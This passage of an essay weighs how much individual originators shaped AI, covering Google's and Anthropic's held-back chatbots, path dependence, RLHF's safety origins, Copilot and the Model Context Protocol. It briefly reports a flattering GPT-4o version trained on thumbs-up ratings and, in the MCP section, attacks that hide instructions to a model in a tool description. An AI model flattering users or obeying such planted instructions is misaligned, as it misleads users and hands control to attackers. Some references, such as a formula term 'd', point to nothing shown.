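Christiano complained that such effects would add up to too much. One reader defended Habryka by replying that this can happen even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose two people start a company worth $10 million, and neither would have done it without the other. The world loses $10 million if either person is missing, so their separate effects add up to $20 million.

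If two teams independently find the same $10 million method at about the same time, removing one team loses almost none of that value, because the other would still have found it.

| Situation | Loss without A | Loss without B | Sum of the two | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Either is enough | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10 million |

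The losses need not add up to the total, because each comes from a different imagined history. ChatGPT was closer to the first row. It needed a capable model, training for conversation, a simple website and a company willing to take the risk, so the people behind each could claim most of its effect.

Economists often use the *Shapley value* to divide a prize. It averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined, and it gives A and B $5 million each in both rows. But it is a poor guide to whether B should do the work. If either person's work is enough and A is certain to finish, B adds nothing and would do better to work on something else.

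### What Google and Anthropic had not released

Two other companies had similar chatbots in November 2022, one of which was Google's LaMDA. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described LaMDA on the podcast Cheeky Pint as an early version of ChatGPT. Google had let the public try a restricted version in 2022, but it had no version fully trained with RLHF, and the one Pichai saw was too toxic to release. He guessed in passing that, had history gone differently, Google would have shipped the product about nine months later.

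LaMDA's first product manager, Gaurav Nemade, is less confident and believes Google would have kept the technology to itself if OpenAI had not forced it to act, according to Kantrowitz in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. Google's leaders worried about bad publicity and remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had started producing Nazi statements within a day. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that executives feared for a search advertising business worth more than $200 billion.

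Statements from the time fit this account better than they fit Pichai's. Four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, a Google representative told the Associated Press that it would be irresponsible for the company to lead the way (Fortune, 2023). When employees asked two weeks after the release whether Google had missed an opportunity, its head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that the company had to be more cautious than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose (Entrepreneur).

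Anthropic was closer to a release. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the training of the first Claude model to spring 2022, while Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, says training ended in the summer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held the model back for more safety testing and to avoid starting a race. He later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay was about six months. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023.

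Without ChatGPT, a comparable assistant would probably have reached the public 4 to 12 months later, or sooner if OpenAI had waited for GPT-4. Anthropic released its assistant in March, but it did not want to start a race and might have waited longer if nobody else had started one.

Perrigo notes that the race began anyway and that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. When several companies have nearly the same product, one company's restraint may do little except determine which of them goes first, but going first can matter for a long time. Pichai thinks Google visibly caught up with the best models only with Gemini 2.5, in March 2025, and ChatGPT still had about 800 million weekly users that October. Some of that audience came from later improvements rather than the head start.

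Being first was not enough either. Meta opened its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to Americans in August 2022, and Character.AI opened its service in September, but neither set off anything like the same reaction.

### How an early choice can last

The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the keyboard to illustrate path dependence, the lasting influence of early events. Typists learned the QWERTY layout, so offices bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. David named three conditions for path dependence. The parts of a system must fit together, as typists and keyboards do, each user must benefit when others make the same choice, and the investment must be hard to reverse. Railways meet all three, and new lines have nearly always copied the track width of their neighbours, even when engineers preferred another.

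Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Customers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also likes a technology more when it has more users:

benefit = natural value + r × number of existing users

Suppose customers value their preferred technology 10 points more than the other, and each user adds r = 2 points to a technology's value. Once B is six users ahead, its popularity is worth 12 extra points, so even customers who naturally prefer A choose B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that every later customer then chooses B too.

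The model shows how much a short lag can matter. If both technologies start with no users, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A comes out slightly earlier and already has three users when B appears, its chance is

(3 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 75%

If r is only 0.2, a technology has to be 51 users ahead to win over everyone, and the same head start raises A's chance to just 53%. A short lag therefore matters much more for a shared format, whose value depends on how many others use it, than for a tool that people use alone. Arthur stressed in an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that small events do not always average out.

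The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard example in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the evidence for August Dvorak's much faster layout came largely from tests he was involved in, and that a government test in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining typists. In 1995 they added that an early choice can last because it is good enough, or because nobody could have known better at the time. They counted it as a market failure only if people knew of a better option and could have switched at a worthwhile cost, and they found hardly any convincing cases.

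Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, also defends the QWERTY keyboard, arguing that it solved the technical problems of its time efficiently. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, rejects Liebowitz and Margolis's categories as of little use to historians and misleading about policy.

Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about the keyboard, but their reply matters less for the question of originators, because an early choice can make a difference without being inefficient. Two equally good formats may put different companies in control or make different kinds of mistake more likely.

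According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, people can remain stuck with an old technology unless the gain from switching exceeds the cost. If a better format would save a company $60,000 over five years, the company won't switch at a cost of $100,000, but it will if coding agents reduce that cost to $20,000. Early choices in software may therefore not last as long as they used to.

### Hardware as a filter on ideas

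In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Researchers knew how to train neural networks with several layers by the 1980s, but the method became dominant only after they began using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did similar work with a handful of graphics chips.

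On this argument, individual originators matter less. Chips of 2017 were good at multiplying large tables of numbers at once, so a design that relied mainly on such multiplication would have had an advantage, whoever devised it. Pichai says that Google's researchers developed the transformer while the company had large numbers of its own AI chips, which also suited these calculations. A rival team with similar chips would have had good reason to develop a similar design.

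Hardware can also make the winning idea harder to replace. Since 2022 Nvidia has sold chips with special circuits and software for transformers. A new design now has to beat the transformer on machines adapted to it, so the choice made in 2017 may last longer than its merits justify. But if the rivals would have chosen much the same design, this effect would have occurred without the eight people who published it.

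### The transformer in public, RLHF as safety research

Google published the transformer openly in 2017, along with code. It obtained a patent in 2019 but has apparently never sued anyone over it, whereas the Wright brothers did sue over their aeroplane patent. OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used the design, only a year after the paper. If Google had kept the transformer secret, outsiders might have taken one to three years to find it, and Google could have used it alone until then. According to Pichai, transformer models produced some of the largest improvements in search quality of the period, so secrecy would have had commercial value.

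The open publication of the transformer mattered a great deal, but it depended more on the year than on the team. Facebook's translation team, the most plausible second discoverer, would probably have published it too, since it had already published its own translator and the code for it. Company policies changed after ChatGPT's success. Google researchers then needed extra approval to publish some AI work, and some feared that rivals would publish first, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. If the design had first appeared in 2023, it might have stayed secret whoever found it.

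A different team would probably have developed RLHF for a different purpose. Christiano wanted to put a simple method into practice so that researchers could see where it failed and work on harder problems, such as judging answers that people can't easily check. The groups in Darmstadt and Heidelberg, the closest substitutes for his team, wanted better summaries and translations. A company with a large app might have trained its models on clicks or time spent, which are cheaper to collect than careful comparisons. The formulas would have been much the same, but the reward would have reflected different judgements.

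The safety purpose behind RLHF had some lasting effects. Anthropic maintains that RLHF was safety research and that without it the company could not have developed Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Christiano preferred RLHF to improvised fixes because developers can change the reward. A second discoverer who cared only about summaries might have left Constitutional AI and changes to the reward until later.

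The safety purpose seems to have influenced what researchers worked on for several years, but to have had much less effect on the assistants themselves. A company with no interest in safety might also have trained on users' thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o. The safety purpose may also have done harm by drawing able people into building language models. Christiano considers this a better argument against the work than anything about RLHF itself.

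### From code completion to a shared protocol

GitHub introduced Copilot in June 2021 as a programmer's assistant that suggested the next few lines of code, which the programmer could accept or ignore. GitHub could instead have presented it as a program that completes whole tasks alone, as later coding agents do.

A second discoverer would almost certainly have chosen completion too. The start-up Tabnine had been selling completion based on GPT-2 since 2019. An agent would also have been impractical with the model behind Copilot, since an early version solved only 29% of a set of short programming problems at the first attempt. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion in a second, but an agent that makes the same mistake may build on it. When models improved, companies moved to agents within a few years, so starting with completion did not hold the field back for long.

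Copilot may have mattered more for what its owners learned from it. Pichai suggests that OpenAI and Microsoft were lucky to see language models used on code, where improvement from one model to the next was easier to see than in ordinary text, and Google may have missed that signal. If so, an early product can influence investment even when that kind of product soon disappears.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the clearest candidate for a form that lasts. Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024 as a free standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. Previously, each application usually needed its own connection to each service, so linking ten applications to 100 services would take 1,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 110 implementations.

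The protocol works in four steps:

1. An application, such as a chatbot, connects to a small program called a server, which represents a service such as a calendar.
2. The server sends a list of its tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs.
3. The application shows this list to the language model, which can then write a request to use a tool.
4. The application passes the request to the server and gives the result back to the model.

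OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025 and Google did so in April, less than five months after the release. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation whose co-founders included OpenAI.

Without Anthropic, a common protocol would probably have arrived six to 18 months later. The need was obvious, and a 2016 Microsoft standard for connecting code editors to programming languages already provided a model. OpenAI is a plausible second discoverer, and its 2023 plugins suggest how its version might have differed. They used an existing format for describing web services but worked only inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed them down about a year later. A similar system run by one company might have left developers supporting two or three formats for a while.

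A different designer might also have handled security differently. The first version of MCP had no standard way for a remote server to check who was using it, and a revision added one in March 2025. Security researchers then showed that an attacker could hide instructions to the model in a tool's description. It is unclear whether a rival would have avoided these problems. But when thousands of services copy a format, a small weakness can cause repeated harm, so d in the earlier formula could be large here.

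MCP meets David's first two conditions well, because applications and services have to fit together and each new service makes the protocol more useful. It meets the third only partly, because a developer can write a program that translates between MCP and another format. Rivals also support MCP, so Anthropic gained little exclusive control. MCP will probably have a lasting effect on how agents connect to services, but not on which company leads.

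### What follows for a small builder or funder

Being early matters most when the lag is long or when something important will happen on a fixed date. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, makes this point about campaigns for better welfare. A reform worth $1 million a year that comes ten years early adds $10 million, while one worth $4 million a year that comes a year early adds only $4 million. A much shorter lead can be enough for a safety technique that must be ready before the system that needs it.

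In other cases someone will soon supply the advance anyway, but many people will copy whichever version they meet first. This can happen with protocols, widely used tests, licences and default settings. A builder then only needs to release a version before others have chosen one, and should spend any spare time making that first version good. Suppose a $300,000 grant could either bring forward by one month a tool worth $200,000 a month, or pay for a security improvement to a new protocol. If the improvement has a 10% chance of adoption and would then save $100,000 a month for five years, its expected value is $600,000, three times the value of getting the tool a month earlier.

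Small groups usually have the most trouble getting their work adopted. Anthropic could build MCP into its own application, but a small team with an identical specification might have found no users. Some small groups have still found users in other ways. LangChain spread because it saved programmers work, and SWE-bench spread because companies needed a hard test. Joining the group that maintains an existing standard may also be easier than starting a rival standard.

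Neither speed nor form matters much when several capable teams are about to release similar tools and users can switch between them in an afternoon. For example, funding another prompting method for word problems would have been a poor use of money in November 2022, when PAL and Program of Thoughts were both nearly finished.

The most serious objection is that competition soon erases early choices, and AI offers plenty of examples. Google caught up with OpenAI's models, agents took over from code completion, Meta replaced the reinforcement learning in its chatbots with a simpler method, and OpenAI abandoned its plugins. Each early form lasted between one and four years. Anyone who assumes that the first version of a technology will shape it for decades should explain why that case would be different.

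The objection is strongest for features that users can compare and change by themselves. It is weaker for weaknesses that users don't notice and for a shared format, since a company gains little by being the only one to abandon it. Later changes also can't recover money already spent or undo a race already begun. In the programming tool example, cutting the standard's life from ten years to two reduces the value of its better form from $12 million to $2.4 million. That is less than the $6 million from arriving three months early but more than the $2 million from arriving one month early.
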